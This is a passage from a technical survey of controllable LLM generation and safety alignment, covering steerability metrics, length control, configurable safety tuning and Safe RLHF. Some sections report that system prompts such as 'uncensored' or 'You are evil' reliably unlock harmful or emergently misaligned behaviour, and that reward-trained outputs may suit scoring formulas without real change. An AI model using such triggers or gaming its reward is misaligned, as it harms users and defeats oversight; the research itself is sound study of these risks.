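The computation needed for labelling depends mainly on the size of the scoring model. Korbak and colleagues argue that it is small compared with pretraining, because the scoring model can be much smaller than the model being trained. In their own toxicity experiment, however, the classifier and the model being trained each had about 124 million parameters. Scoring a text takes roughly a third of the computation of training a model of the same size on it, so labelling would have added about a third to the computation for pretraining. For a model 100 times larger, the same classifier would add well under 1%.

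Finer labels take more compute to produce. Castillo and colleagues had to run Gemma over all their text to find the active features. This took 5% to 10% of their computing budget, but only because they labelled 54 billion tokens once and then reused them. They estimate that labelling a dataset large enough to avoid repetition would take about half as much compute as the pretraining run. Developers who already know they want to control toxicity can get a toxicity label with far less compute.

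The general set of units reduces the need to choose labels in advance, but doesn't remove it. Users can request only what some combination of the 844 units can express, and the units come from features that another model happened to represent. When Castillo and colleagues converted one-sentence descriptions into settings, the results had an average similarity of only 0.41 to settings derived from examples, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Fine-tuning methods such as SteerLM are more flexible here, because adding an attribute requires repeating only the last stage of training, which takes the least compute.

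It is also uncertain how well these findings carry over to frontier models. Korbak and colleagues used one model size, and the largest model that Castillo and colleagues trained had 3 billion parameters. Korbak and colleagues mention that PaLM 2, a large Google model from 2023, got good results on toxicity with control tokens on only a fraction of its pretraining text. This suggests that developers can use the method at a much larger scale without labelling everything, but it doesn't show how much the tokens contributed or whether early labels still work better than late ones. Larger models might gain more from early labels because it is harder to make them forget what they have learned, but current models also go through far more post-training than the models in these experiments, which might reduce the gain.

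## How closely outputs follow the setting: length, toxicity and harmlessness

People can rely on a setting only if they can predict what changing it will do. A setting for length, toxicity or any other attribute has to pass five tests:

- Direction: raising the setting raises the measured property.
- Calibration: the output has the requested value, or comes close to it.
- Range: the lowest and highest settings are far enough apart to be useful.
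- Independence: other properties stay as they were.
- Generalisation: all of this holds for prompts and combinations of settings that training did not include.

A model that passes one of these tests may still fail the others. For example, changing SteerLM's toxicity setting moved average toxicity in the right direction, but the range was narrow and the chosen value poorly predicted the toxicity of the output.

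### Measuring how far an output misses

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that separates calibration errors from side effects. A model rewrites a text on request, and formulas score the text before and after on several attributes, each scaled from 0 to 1. The original text, the request and the result are then points $z_0$, $z^*$ and $\hat z$ in the same space. The steering error is the distance between the request and the result, $\lVert z^* - \hat z \rVert$.

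They split the error $z^* - \hat z$ into a part $e_\parallel$ that lies along the requested change and a part $e_\perp$ at right angles to it. Two further measures follow:

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\lVert e_\parallel \rVert}{\lVert z^* - z_0 \rVert}, \qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{\lVert e_\perp \rVert}{\lVert \hat z - z_0 \rVert}.$$

Miscalibration is the overshoot or undershoot divided by the size of the requested change. Orthogonality is the size of the side effects divided by the size of the total change. Suppose a text scores 0.3 for reading difficulty and 0.4 for formality, and a user wants a difficulty of 0.7 with no change in formality. The model returns a text that scores 0.6 on both. The steering error is about 0.22. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, because the model fell a quarter short of the requested change in difficulty. Orthogonality is 0.2/0.36 ≈ 0.55, because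 the text also became more formal.

The main test had 2,048 requests, with 32 goals for each of 64 source texts. The attributes were reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length in words. Each request changed three of them, using "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones. Chang and colleagues sampled the goals evenly, so unusual requests such as "more formal but shorter" counted as much as common ones.

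The models did better than chance, but not by a wide margin. Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for random results. Larger models were better calibrated, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B model. Side effects hardly improved, and the lowest median orthogonality was 0.718, also from Llama 3.3 70B. More detailed instructions in the prompt did not solve the problem.

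Steering is hard partly because some attributes usually occur together. When Chang and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B for text that was harder to read and didn't mention formality, it also wrote more formally. Its steering error was 0.404 on requests that changed difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.535 on requests that changed them in opposite directions. None of these models learned from conditioning labels, but labelled SFT would face the same problem if its data contained few texts that are both hard to read and informal.

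The models could write better responses than they usually did. When Chang and colleagues sampled four rewrites from Llama 3.1 8B and kept the one closest to the request, the median steering error fell to 0.404, below GPT-4.1's 0.429 with one attempt. Each further doubling of the number of samples lowered the error by at most 0.031, so improving accuracy this way takes a lot of computation.

They then trained the 8B model with reinforcement learning, using the steering error as a penalty. This experiment had only two attributes, difficulty and formality, and each request changed one of them. The table gives averages on texts not used in training.

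| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Original model, best of 128 samples | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained on the full steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

The original model's low orthogonality is misleading. The model had few side effects because it made very little of the requested change and copied 13% of the texts word for word. Any measurement of side effects therefore needs a measurement of the intended effect as well. Training on the full error more than halved the steering error and stopped the copying, but about the same proportion of the change was unwanted. The formulas that scored the test also supplied the reward, so some of the improvement may come from text that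 suits the formulas without seeming harder or more formal to a reader.

Calibration is easier to see when the user specifies a numeric value. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, compared two ways of applying a style setting from 1 to 7 to Qwen3-8B. The first method wrote the number into the prompt, as in "formality: 2/7", which resembles a SteerLM label except that the model had not been trained on it. The second compared the model's predictions with and without a phrase such as "in a formal tone" and multiplied the difference by $\lambda$, which does the same job as the power $w$ in Frans and colleagues' method.

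A language model rated the style of each output from 1 to 7, and Chao Zhang and colleagues fitted a line to the requested and rated values. Perfect calibration would give a slope of 1. The slope was 0.32 for numbers in the prompt and 0.61 for scaled predictions, so moving the setting from 1 to 7 raised the rating by about 1.9 and 3.7 points. The 0.61 slope comes from values of $\lambda$ between −10 and 10, but the sliders in the finished tool cover only 0 to 3, so their slope may differ. The ratings are also rough, because the model's ratings agreed only moderately with people's.

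Sliders can help even when outputs follow them imperfectly. Twelve people tried to reproduce target texts with the finished tool and with an ordinary chat interface. Their best attempts met an average of 3.61 of four style requirements with the tool and 3.31 with chat.

Other work tests a wider range of requests. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) examines prompting and changes to a model's internal activations, and reports that control weakens as the requested concept becomes more specific. *RealControlBench* (2026) adds tool use, reasoning length, safety and tasks that take many turns, and measures whether the model stays useful while meeting the target. Long tasks test a setting more strictly than single replies because the effect has to last.

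### Length, which a program can count

Length is the easiest attribute to check. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues added a maximum word count to each of 802 ordinary prompts. Each limit was the length of the shortest of the answers three strong models had given to that prompt without a limit. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit on 49% of prompts and Claude 3 Opus on 37%.

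Yuan and colleagues' training method, length-instruction fine-tuning (LIFT), adds length limits to a preference dataset so that the preferred answer depends on the limit. Suppose raters preferred a 200-word answer to a 100-word one. LIFT makes two training examples from this pair. With a limit of 210 words, both answers fit and the longer one is still preferred. With a limit of 150 words, the longer answer is over the limit, so the shorter one is preferred. Yuan and colleagues trained on these new pairs and the original ones with DPO.

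| Model | Over the limit after ordinary DPO | Over the limit after LIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Base | 65.8% | 7.1% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 15.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 58.1% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 7.1% | 3.1% |

The method also generalised to much shorter limits. Yuan and colleagues cut the limits to as little as a tenth of their original values, putting nearly all of them below 50 words, a range with few training examples. The LIFT version of Llama 2 70B Base still exceeded fewer than 10% of the limits, while the ordinary DPO version exceeded almost all of the shortest ones. Performance on prompts without limits stayed about the same.

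A model can obey an upper limit by always answering briefly, so these results don't show how well it can hit an exact length. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, tested that with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Each training prompt ended with "Think for $n^*$ tokens", where $n^*$ was a random number between 100 and 4,000. They trained the model on maths problems with GRPO and this reward for a response of $n$ tokens:

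$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,|n^* - n|, \qquad \alpha = 0.0003.$$

Missing the target by 1,000 tokens reduces the reward by 0.3, and missing it by about 3,300 reduces the reward as much as a wrong answer does. The penalty applies whether the output is too long or too short.

"L1: Controlling How Long A Reasoning Model Thinks With Reinforcement Learning" reports that L1 missed the requested length by about 3% on maths problems. This figure compares the average length with the target, so overshoots and undershoots cancel out. If half the responses to a request for 1,000 tokens have 700 and the other half have 1,300, the error in the average is zero, although every response is off by 30%. The root-mean-square error is a better guide to how far a single response may be from the target, because overshoots and undershoots don't cancel in it.

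| Type of question | Model | Error in average length | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | L1 | 3.0% | 18.4% |
| Maths | L1 with 500 more training steps | 3.2% | 10.0% |
| General reasoning | L1 | 21.2% | 31.4% |
| General reasoning | L1 with 500 more training steps | 10.9% | 16.8% |
| General knowledge | L1 | 40.5% | 42.6% |
| General knowledge | L1 with 500 more training steps | 23.6% | 33.5% |

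Outputs followed the length setting much less closely on types of question not included in training. On general knowledge questions, the length errors were largest when the requested reasoning was long, which Aggarwal and Welleck think such questions mostly don't need. More training, though only on maths problems, reduced the length errors on all types of question. It also slightly reduced the number of correct answers at high token budgets, perhaps because the model exceeded the budget less often on hard problems.

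A second version, L1-Max, treats the requested number of tokens as a maximum. A correct answer gets more reward the further it stays below the limit, up to a cap, and less as it goes over. Exact control lowered accuracy by about one percentage point compared with the same model trained without length targets, while L1-Max matched that model's accuracy. Using the same number of tokens on every problem wastes some on easy ones, so many users would do better with a limit than with an exact target.

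LIFT and L1 both put the requested length in the prompt, as attribute-conditioned SFT does. Unlike SFT on relabelled responses, they also penalise responses that miss that length. Their results are evidence that a number in the prompt can control length accurately, but not that attribute-conditioned SFT alone would be as accurate.

*LARFT* (2026) reintroduces relabelling in another form. It combines reinforcement learning on length with exercises in which the model identifies the actual length of a text it has just written. The idea is that a model needs to recognise a length before it can produce it reliably. Across four base models, the method raised scores on three length benchmarks by an average of 20.9 points and lowered scores on four tests of general ability by 1.5 points.

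### Length and effort settings in commercial models

Few companies publish as much detail about these settings as NVIDIA or the South Korean technology company NAVER. NVIDIA trained its medium-effort mode with SFT and reinforcement learning. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), NAVER trained its reasoning model with L1's two rewards. This method combines reinforcement learning with a label in the prompt that sets a maximum number of tokens, chosen from five values between 1,024 and 16,384. Training used the exact-length reward for about 300 steps and then the maximum-length reward for about 100.

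OpenAI and Anthropic also let developers choose how much effort a model puts into a response, and OpenAI has a separate setting for verbosity. These settings resemble conditioning labels, but they aren't evidence of how either company trained its models, because a company could produce the same behaviour with labelled SFT, a length reward, an instruction automatically added to the prompt, or a token limit. Yuan and colleagues note that Anthropic's system prompt for Claude 3, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, asked for concise answers to very simple questions and thorough answers to complex ones. They knew of no systematic test of how well such instructions work.

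### Why harm is harder to calibrate than length

Different programs will count nearly the same number of words in a response, but different classifiers may give it different toxicity scores, and those scores have no natural unit. A single classifier's scores can also change. An update to the Perspective API, for example, lowered the scores of Quark's outputs by a quarter. A user who asks for a toxicity of 3 is therefore asking for a score on the scale of a particular version of a particular classifier.

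The range of possible outputs also depends on the prompt. A model can answer almost any question in 50 or 500 words, but it can't sensibly give a moderately harmful answer to a question about the boiling point of water. A dangerous request may allow little between a refusal and a harmful answer. An average score of 0.5 could then mean that half the responses are harmless and half are dangerous, which isn't what someone choosing a middle setting wants.

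Harm is also often rare, so measuring it takes many samples. If 1% of a model's responses are harmful, a developer who checks 300 of them has about a 5% chance of finding none ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). A few dozen responses can show that a length setting is badly off, but not that a harmlessness setting is safe.

What counts as harmful depends on where the text will appear, and a single scale can't express this, however well a developer calibrates it.

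### Switching a safety rule on and off

The simplest safety setting has two values. In *Configurable Safety Tuning of Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*, Gallego (2024) trained models to follow either of two system prompts, one describing a harmless assistant and the other an uncensored one. A language model wrote an unrestricted answer to each question, then criticised it and rewrote it safely. Training treated the safe answer as preferred under the harmless prompt and the original as preferred under the uncensored one, so DPO could use each pair twice.

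The table shows how often responses to harmful requests matched the system prompt, with 1 as a perfect score. Ordinary DPO used the same answers, but only with the "harmless" prompt.

| Model | Training | "Harmless" prompt | "Uncensored" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | None | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| OpenHermes 7B | Ordinary DPO | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| OpenHermes 7B | Configurable | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | None | 0.88 | 0.65 |
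| SOLAR 10.7B | Ordinary DPO | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | Configurable | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The switch worked almost perfectly, and scores on general knowledge and reasoning did not drop. But the test used the same two system prompts as training, so it gives little evidence about other wordings, and a switch has no intermediate values to calibrate. *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data* (2025) extends the approach to graded levels. A rubric describes a scale, such as formality or safety level, and other language models write responses for different scores on it. The preferred response in each training pair depends on the score that the system prompt describes.

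### Describing what is allowed

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Safety Alignment*, replaced the scale with a written policy, which they call a safety config. One example, for a game developer, allows blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. With a written policy, nobody has to decide how much violence a "6" represents, although the model still has to interpret the policy correctly.

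The risky prompts in the training data were sorted into eight categories of risk, such as violence and privacy violations. A config can allow any subset of these categories, which gives $2^8 = 256$ possibilities, and ten templates turned these into 2,560 texts. The responses came from GPT-4o and a version of it fine-tuned to refuse less often. Each response received a small penalty for every allowed risk it contained, a medium penalty for not addressing the request and a large penalty for every forbidden risk. A refusal therefore scores better than a forbidden answer but worse than a useful answer that follows the config. Training used 122,000 pairs of responses, starting with SFT on the better response in each pair, followed by DPO.

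Their main measure multiplies a helpfulness score $h$ from 0 to 1 by a safety score $f$, which is 1 if the response follows the config and −1 if it doesn't, and averages the result over $n$ responses:

$$\text{CoSA-Score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_j f_j.$$

A model that refuses everything scores 0. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 3,200 prompts with eight configs, three of which involved kinds of risk held out of training.

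| Method | Score, familiar configs | Helpful and safe | Helpful but unsafe | Score, new configs | Helpful but unsafe, new configs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Config and five examples in the prompt | 0.217 | 28.6% | 1.8% | 0.141 | 3.0% |
| SFT only | 0.238 | 47.5% | 17.2% | 0.189 | 15.8% |
| SFT and DPO | 0.408 | 52.0% | 5.2% | 0.293 | 8.0% |
| SFT and DPO, with a self-check | 0.368 | 45.5% | 3.0% | 0.274 | 4.0% |

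Training made the model much more useful under permissive policies, and much of the improvement carried over to new policies. But the trained model also gave more forbidden answers than the untrained one, which refused more often. In the SFT-only row, the most relevant one for comparison with labelled SFT, the model learned to answer requests it used to refuse but not to stay within the policy. Unsafe answers fell from 17.2% to 5.2% only when DPO penalised the worse response in each pair. The comparison with labelled SFT is inexact because this SFT used only good examples for each policy, whereas SteerLM and Quark also train on bad responses with matching labels.

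The last row shows a problem with using a single score. In the self-check, the model reviewed each response and replaced any it judged unsafe with a refusal. This cut unsafe answers by about two-fifths under familiar configs and by half under new ones, but it lowered the score because it also removed some helpful answers. A developer with a strict limit on unsafe answers might still prefer the self-checked version.

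Jingyu Zhang and colleagues also had people evaluate responses to 200 prompts written for five realistic policies, such as that of a book publisher in Arab and Islamic regions. The trained model was helpful and safe 77% of the time and helpful but unsafe 8% of the time. It and a weaker model both still gave some unsafe answers when the policy allowed only part of a request. Such a policy therefore usefully changes the model's behaviour, but it doesn't keep unsafe answers below a level the developer chose.

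### Who may change the setting

If a model can write less harmful text on request, someone may be able to request more harmful text. This risk applies to every method that trains on bad outputs with accurate labels, and Yang and colleagues accept that it applies to conditional training in general, not just to Rewards-in-Context. When Gallego used a system prompt that asked for uncensored answers, the two models gave them to 12% and 0% of harmful requests after ordinary DPO, and to 100% and 96% after configurable training. Ordinary DPO may only have hidden the behaviour, and the test didn't include determined attackers, but configurable training deliberately kept the behaviour easy to trigger with a system prompt.

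Developers can remove the harmful settings before release. This is simple with Quark, which needs only its top reward token at inference, so a developer can delete the others from the vocabulary or program the software to reject them. Labels written in ordinary words or digits are harder to remove. A user could type something that looks like a SteerLM label into a message, so the software has to keep user text separate from the real label. Deleting a token also leaves the rest of the network unchanged, including whatever the model learned about writing toxic text, which another prompt may still bring out.

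Another reply is to give only certain people access to the setting. Jingyu Zhang and colleagues propose that an organisation's safety experts write a config, which the model provider reviews and, if necessary, edits. End users get only a version of the model with that config fixed in the system prompt. The proposal also relies on the model ignoring users who try to override the config, so the researchers suggest combining their method with training that teaches models to prioritise system prompts over user messages.

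Access control works only while the provider runs the model. Anyone who downloads the parameters can write any label or system prompt, and can also fine-tune the model. The risk that labelled training adds to an openly released model therefore depends on how much easier it makes misuse. Gallego's comparison suggests that labelled training can make a simple request much more effective.

### Does the "bad" behaviour leak into ordinary use?

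A user who never asks for bad behaviour could still get it if the label is missing. Suppose some training examples have no label but the same mix of good and bad responses as the rest. A perfectly trained model will reproduce that mix whenever the label is absent. In the earlier example with mild, rude and abusive responses, leaving out the "good" label would raise mean toxicity from 0.133 to 0.215. Developers can fix this by having the software always supply the label, or by training the model on unlabelled good responses.

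Research on inoculation prompting gives more direct evidence. Developers fine-tune a model on data that show an unwanted trait, adding an instruction that requests the trait, and then leave out the instruction when people use the model. The instruction works like a "bad" label, but it is meant to keep the trait out of default behaviour rather than offer it as a setting.

Fine-tuning a model on code with security flaws can cause emergent misalignment, in which the model also becomes malicious in conversations unrelated to code. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained models on such code with a system prompt that described a malicious, evil assistant. Afterwards the models showed no emergent misalignment without a system prompt, or with one that described a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. This suggests that a model can learn bad behaviour under a label without showing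 it by default.

The behaviour was still easy to bring out. The system prompt "You are evil" did so, although its wording differed from the training prompt. "You write insecure code" also did so to some degree, and even a prompt telling the model to write secure code had an effect. Blocking the exact wording used in training would not have stopped any of these. The secure-code prompt is the most worrying for ordinary use, because a well-meaning developer might write it.

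Jingyu Zhang and colleagues' results are more reassuring about default behaviour. Their training data included responses with violence and other risks under configs that allowed them, yet the model averaged 98.7% on four general safety tests both before and after training. Here and in the inoculation experiment, the training data clearly linked the bad behaviour to a request for it. Labels from a noisy classifier would make that link less reliable.

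## How Lagrangian fine-tuning holds a cost under a limit

Lagrangian fine-tuning measures the average cost of the model's responses and adjusts a penalty to keep that average within a limit, unlike training on labelled examples. Dai and colleagues applied this method to language models in Safe RLHF, which later researchers have both built on and used as a baseline.

### A cost score with a meaningful zero

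In Safe RLHF, crowdworkers first mark each response as safe or unsafe. A response is safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, privacy violations and self-harm. The crowdworkers then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Raters agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

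The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model with the usual pairwise loss. Scores from that loss have no fixed zero, so Dai and colleagues add the safety labels to the loss for the cost model:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(C(y_w,x) - C(y_l,x)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_w\, C(y_w,x)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_l\, C(y_l,x)\big)\big].$$

Here $y_w$ is the more harmful response of the pair, and $s$ is $+1$ for a response marked unsafe and $-1$ for one marked safe. The second part pushes the costs of unsafe responses above 0 and the costs of safe ones below it, so 0 becomes the boundary between them.

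### Alternating between the model and the multiplier

Ideally, every response would have a cost of 0 or less. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and limited the average cost instead. With $b$ as the constraint threshold and $\lambda$ as the Lagrange multiplier, the problem becomes

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \Big\{ -\mathbb{E}[R(y,x)] + \lambda \big(\mathbb{E}[C(y,x)] - b\big) \Big\}.$$

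If a model's average cost is above the limit $b$, raising $\lambda$ can make the penalty as large as necessary, so that model can't be the solution. If the average is below $b$, the best $\lambda$ is 0, which leaves only the reward in the objective.

Training alternates between two updates. The model writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward and cost models score them, and PPO shifts probability towards responses with a high value of

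$$\frac{R(y,x) - \lambda\, C(y,x)}{1 + \lambda},$$

subject to a KL penalty. Dividing by $1 + \lambda$ keeps the combined score on a similar scale as $\lambda$ changes. It also keeps the KL penalty from becoming negligible when $\lambda$ is large, which limits how far the cost can push the model from its reference. The program then updates the multiplier using a moving average of recent costs, $\bar C$:

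$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, (\bar C - b).$$

With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.04, a multiplier $\lambda$ of 1 and an average cost 2 points above the limit, $\lambda$ rises by about 8%. If $\lambda$ had fallen to 0.1, the same excess would raise it by only 0.8%. The penalty therefore recovers slowly after the model has spent a long time well within the limit.

### The limit in the three-response example

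In the earlier example, the mild, rude and abusive responses had toxicity of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. Suppose the reference model writes them as often as they occur in the data, all three are equally helpful, $\beta = 1$, and the developer allows a mean toxicity of at most 0.15. For a given multiplier, the KL-penalised optimum is

$$p_\lambda(y) \propto p_0(y)\, \exp\!\big(-\lambda\, C(y)/\beta\big).$$

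| Multiplier | Mild | Rude | Abusive | Mean toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.215 |
| 1 | 0.771 | 0.204 | 0.025 | 0.181 |
| 2.47 | 0.847 | 0.144 | 0.008 | 0.150 |
| 5 | 0.925 | 0.074 | 0.001 | 0.123 |

At the solution, the multiplier is about 2.47 and mean toxicity is exactly at the limit. A larger multiplier would reduce toxicity further, but once the limit is met, the added KL penalty would lower the objective. If the developer allowed a mean of 0.25, the reference model would already meet the limit and the multiplier would be 0.

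Conditioning on "good" gives a mean of 0.133, which the developer did not choose. The constraint gives the requested mean of 0.15, but the abusive response still appears about once in 120 attempts.

### Three rounds of Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, an SFT model that gave harmful responses to about half of their evaluation prompts. They ran the procedure three times, each time collecting new responses and ratings and training new reward and cost models. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the latest model to find prompts that still produced harmful responses.

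| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting multiplier | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Learning rate of the multiplier | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Cost model's accuracy on safety labels | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% |

Human raters judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's after the third round. In human comparisons, the final model's Elo rating was 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, which correspond to expected win rates of about 89% and 80%.

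Each round also added data aimed at the model's remaining weaknesses, so the constraint wasn't the only cause of these large improvements. In a narrower test that used only the first round's responses, ordinary RLHF with a single overall preference made the model more helpful but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

The harm rate also can't be calculated directly from the cost limit. An average cost of −3, for example, doesn't imply that 2.45% of responses will be harmful. A developer who wants a rate below 1% has to choose a limit, train the model and count the harmful responses.

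Dai and colleagues then compared the changing multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. GPT-4 judged each trained model's responses against Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one property at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results but still did worse than Safe RLHF.

In theory, a fixed weight can do as well as the constraint. In the three-response example, a fixed weight of 2.47 gives the same optimum. The researchers may not have tried the best fixed weight for Alpaca-7B, which is perhaps between 2 and 5, or changing the weight during training may itself have helped. Either way, the constrained run reached a good balance without a search over seven runs.

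### Why the multiplier can overshoot

The multiplier responds to costs already measured, so it keeps rising until the average cost falls below the limit. By then it may be much higher than necessary, making the model too cautious. The multiplier then falls, and the harm can return.

The three-response example shows this with a simple update, $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\, \lambda + \alpha(\text{mean toxicity} - 0.15))$. Suppose the model reaches the exact optimum for the current multiplier before each update. With $\alpha = 20$, the multiplier rises from 0 to 1.3, 1.8 and 2.0, and eventually settles at 2.47. With $\alpha = 200$, it jumps from 0 to 13.0, then moves to 3.4, 0.8 and 8.0. Stopping after the third of these updates would give a model with a mean toxicity of 0.186, well over the limit.

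Real models make only partial progress between updates, which causes a further problem. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, explain it with a problem in which one variable tries to raise a product and the other tries to lower it. With one number on each side, the updates are

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - \alpha x_t.$$

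The solution is $x = y = 0$, but each update multiplies the distance from it by $\sqrt{1 + \alpha^2}$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the distance grows by 64% over 100 updates. Because the path circles the solution, the average of all the points can be close to it even though the last point is not.

This matters because standard guarantees for alternating methods apply to the average over training, while developers usually release the last model. Averaging a neural network's parameters doesn't average its output probabilities, so a developer can't simply release the average instead. The KL penalty steadies the model's side, but the multiplier's side has no similar term, so the usual convergence proofs don't apply, as Li and colleagues point out. These arguments identify a risk but don't establish how often it causes serious trouble, and Dai and colleagues still obtained useful models in all three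 rounds.

### Steadier ways to set the multiplier

Li and colleagues propose an optimistic update. In each round, the algorithm provisionally updates the model and the multiplier from earlier values. It then returns to the starting point and makes the real update using the provisional values. This counteracts the circling because the model and the multiplier are each updated using a prediction of the other's next value.

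They prove that the last model converges to the best one if the algorithm can choose any output distribution. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that the reference model gives every response some probability, and that at least one model satisfies every constraint with some margin. The last assumption, Slater's condition, is often reasonable for harmlessness because a model that refuses dangerous requests usually satisfies the limit. For a real neural network, they prove only that the last model gets near the optimum, at a distance that depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent. They list the algorithm and its proofs as their contributions, and neither measures how much steadier the training of a large language model would be.

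A different approach finds the multiplier before training the model. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*. Substituting the exact optimum for each multiplier into the Lagrangian leaves a function of $\lambda$ alone. For a single prompt, it is

$$D(\lambda) = \beta \log \sum_y p_0(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(y) - \lambda C(y)}{\beta}\right) + \lambda b.$$

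The function is convex, so a downhill search reaches its minimum, which is at 2.47 in the three-response example. Developers can then train the model once with the multiplier fixed at that value, so it cannot oscillate during training. Li and colleagues object that the formula assumes the trained model will match the exact optimum. If it doesn't, its average cost may be above the limit even with the correct multiplier, and no later update corrects it.

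Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, replace PPO with DPO. Their method first trains one model with ordinary DPO on helpfulness comparisons. In the exact solution for a given multiplier, the cost of a response satisfies

$$C(y,x) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(R(y,x) - \beta \log \frac{p_\lambda(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)} - \beta \log Z(x)\right).$$

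The term with $Z(x)$ cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt, and the helpfulness model supplies the difference in reward. Developers can therefore train the final model directly on the harmlessness comparisons. This takes two trained models, whereas Safe RLHF needs three: a reward model, a cost model and the final language model.

Du and colleagues' guarantee has the same weakness as the standard ones. The algorithm trains a model for each of $K$ multipliers and returns one at random. Part of the bound on its excess cost shrinks as $1/\sqrt{K}$, and the rest depends on how accurately people's ratings estimate the cost and how well the comparisons cover the models' responses. In their main tests, they avoided the repeated updates by fixing the multiplier at 1, 2, 3 or 4. These versions trained on a single GPU, but a fixed multiplier doesn't enforce a limit.

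They also tested a version that adjusts the multiplier. It started from the model trained with a multiplier of 2 and used an existing cost model from the Safe RLHF project to measure costs. Less than an hour of further training on four GPUs improved the results considerably. Both versions beat all the alternatives on prompts from TruthfulQA, but the final Safe RLHF model did better on the Safe RLHF test prompts. Scores on both datasets came from the Safe RLHF project's own reward and cost models, which may have favoured models trained with similar reward and cost models.

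Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, remove the multiplier update altogether. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[R(y,x)] - \lambda \max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}[C(y,x)] - b\big)$$

with a fixed $\lambda$. The penalty applies only when the average is over the limit, so the developer doesn't need to find exactly the right weight. In the three-response example, any penalty of 2.47 or more gives a mean toxicity of 0.15, whereas an ordinary fixed weight of 5 gives 0.123. A penalty of 1 is too weak and leaves the mean at 0.181.

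Their theorem states that, without a KL penalty, the best solution earns at least as much reward as the constrained optimum and exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$, provided that $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$. The constrained optimum incurs no penalty, so a model that exceeds the limit must earn enough extra reward to offset its penalty. Strictly, this argument requires replacing $R_{\max}$, the largest absolute reward, with the full width of the reward range. If rewards run from −1 to 1, guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.01 requires a $\lambda$ of at least 200 rather than 100.

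Pandit and colleagues used a moderate penalty and did not calculate it from $R_{\max}$, so the theorem doesn't bound how far their trained model might exceed the limit. The theorem also applies only to the best possible solution, which may be hard to reach with a penalty that switches on and off at the limit.

### Unsafe responses behind a safe average

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) addresses a problem that remains even if the algorithm meets the limit exactly. Suppose a model answers two prompts with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of 0, but the second response is unsafe. Peng and colleagues call this safety compensation. It can leave unsafe responses uncorrected, because the multiplier falls once the average is low enough. In their experiment, training with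 the usual constraint did not make a model safer when its average cost started below the limit, even though nearly half its responses were unsafe.

Their method, RePO, sets negative costs to 0 before averaging:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[R(y,x)] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, C(y,x))\big], \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \min\!\Big(\lambda_t + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, C(y,x))\big],\; \lambda_{\max}\Big),$$

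again with a KL penalty. The costs in the example become 0 and 5, so the very safe response no longer offsets the unsafe one. In each batch, training considers only helpfulness for the safe responses and weighs helpfulness against cost for the unsafe ones.

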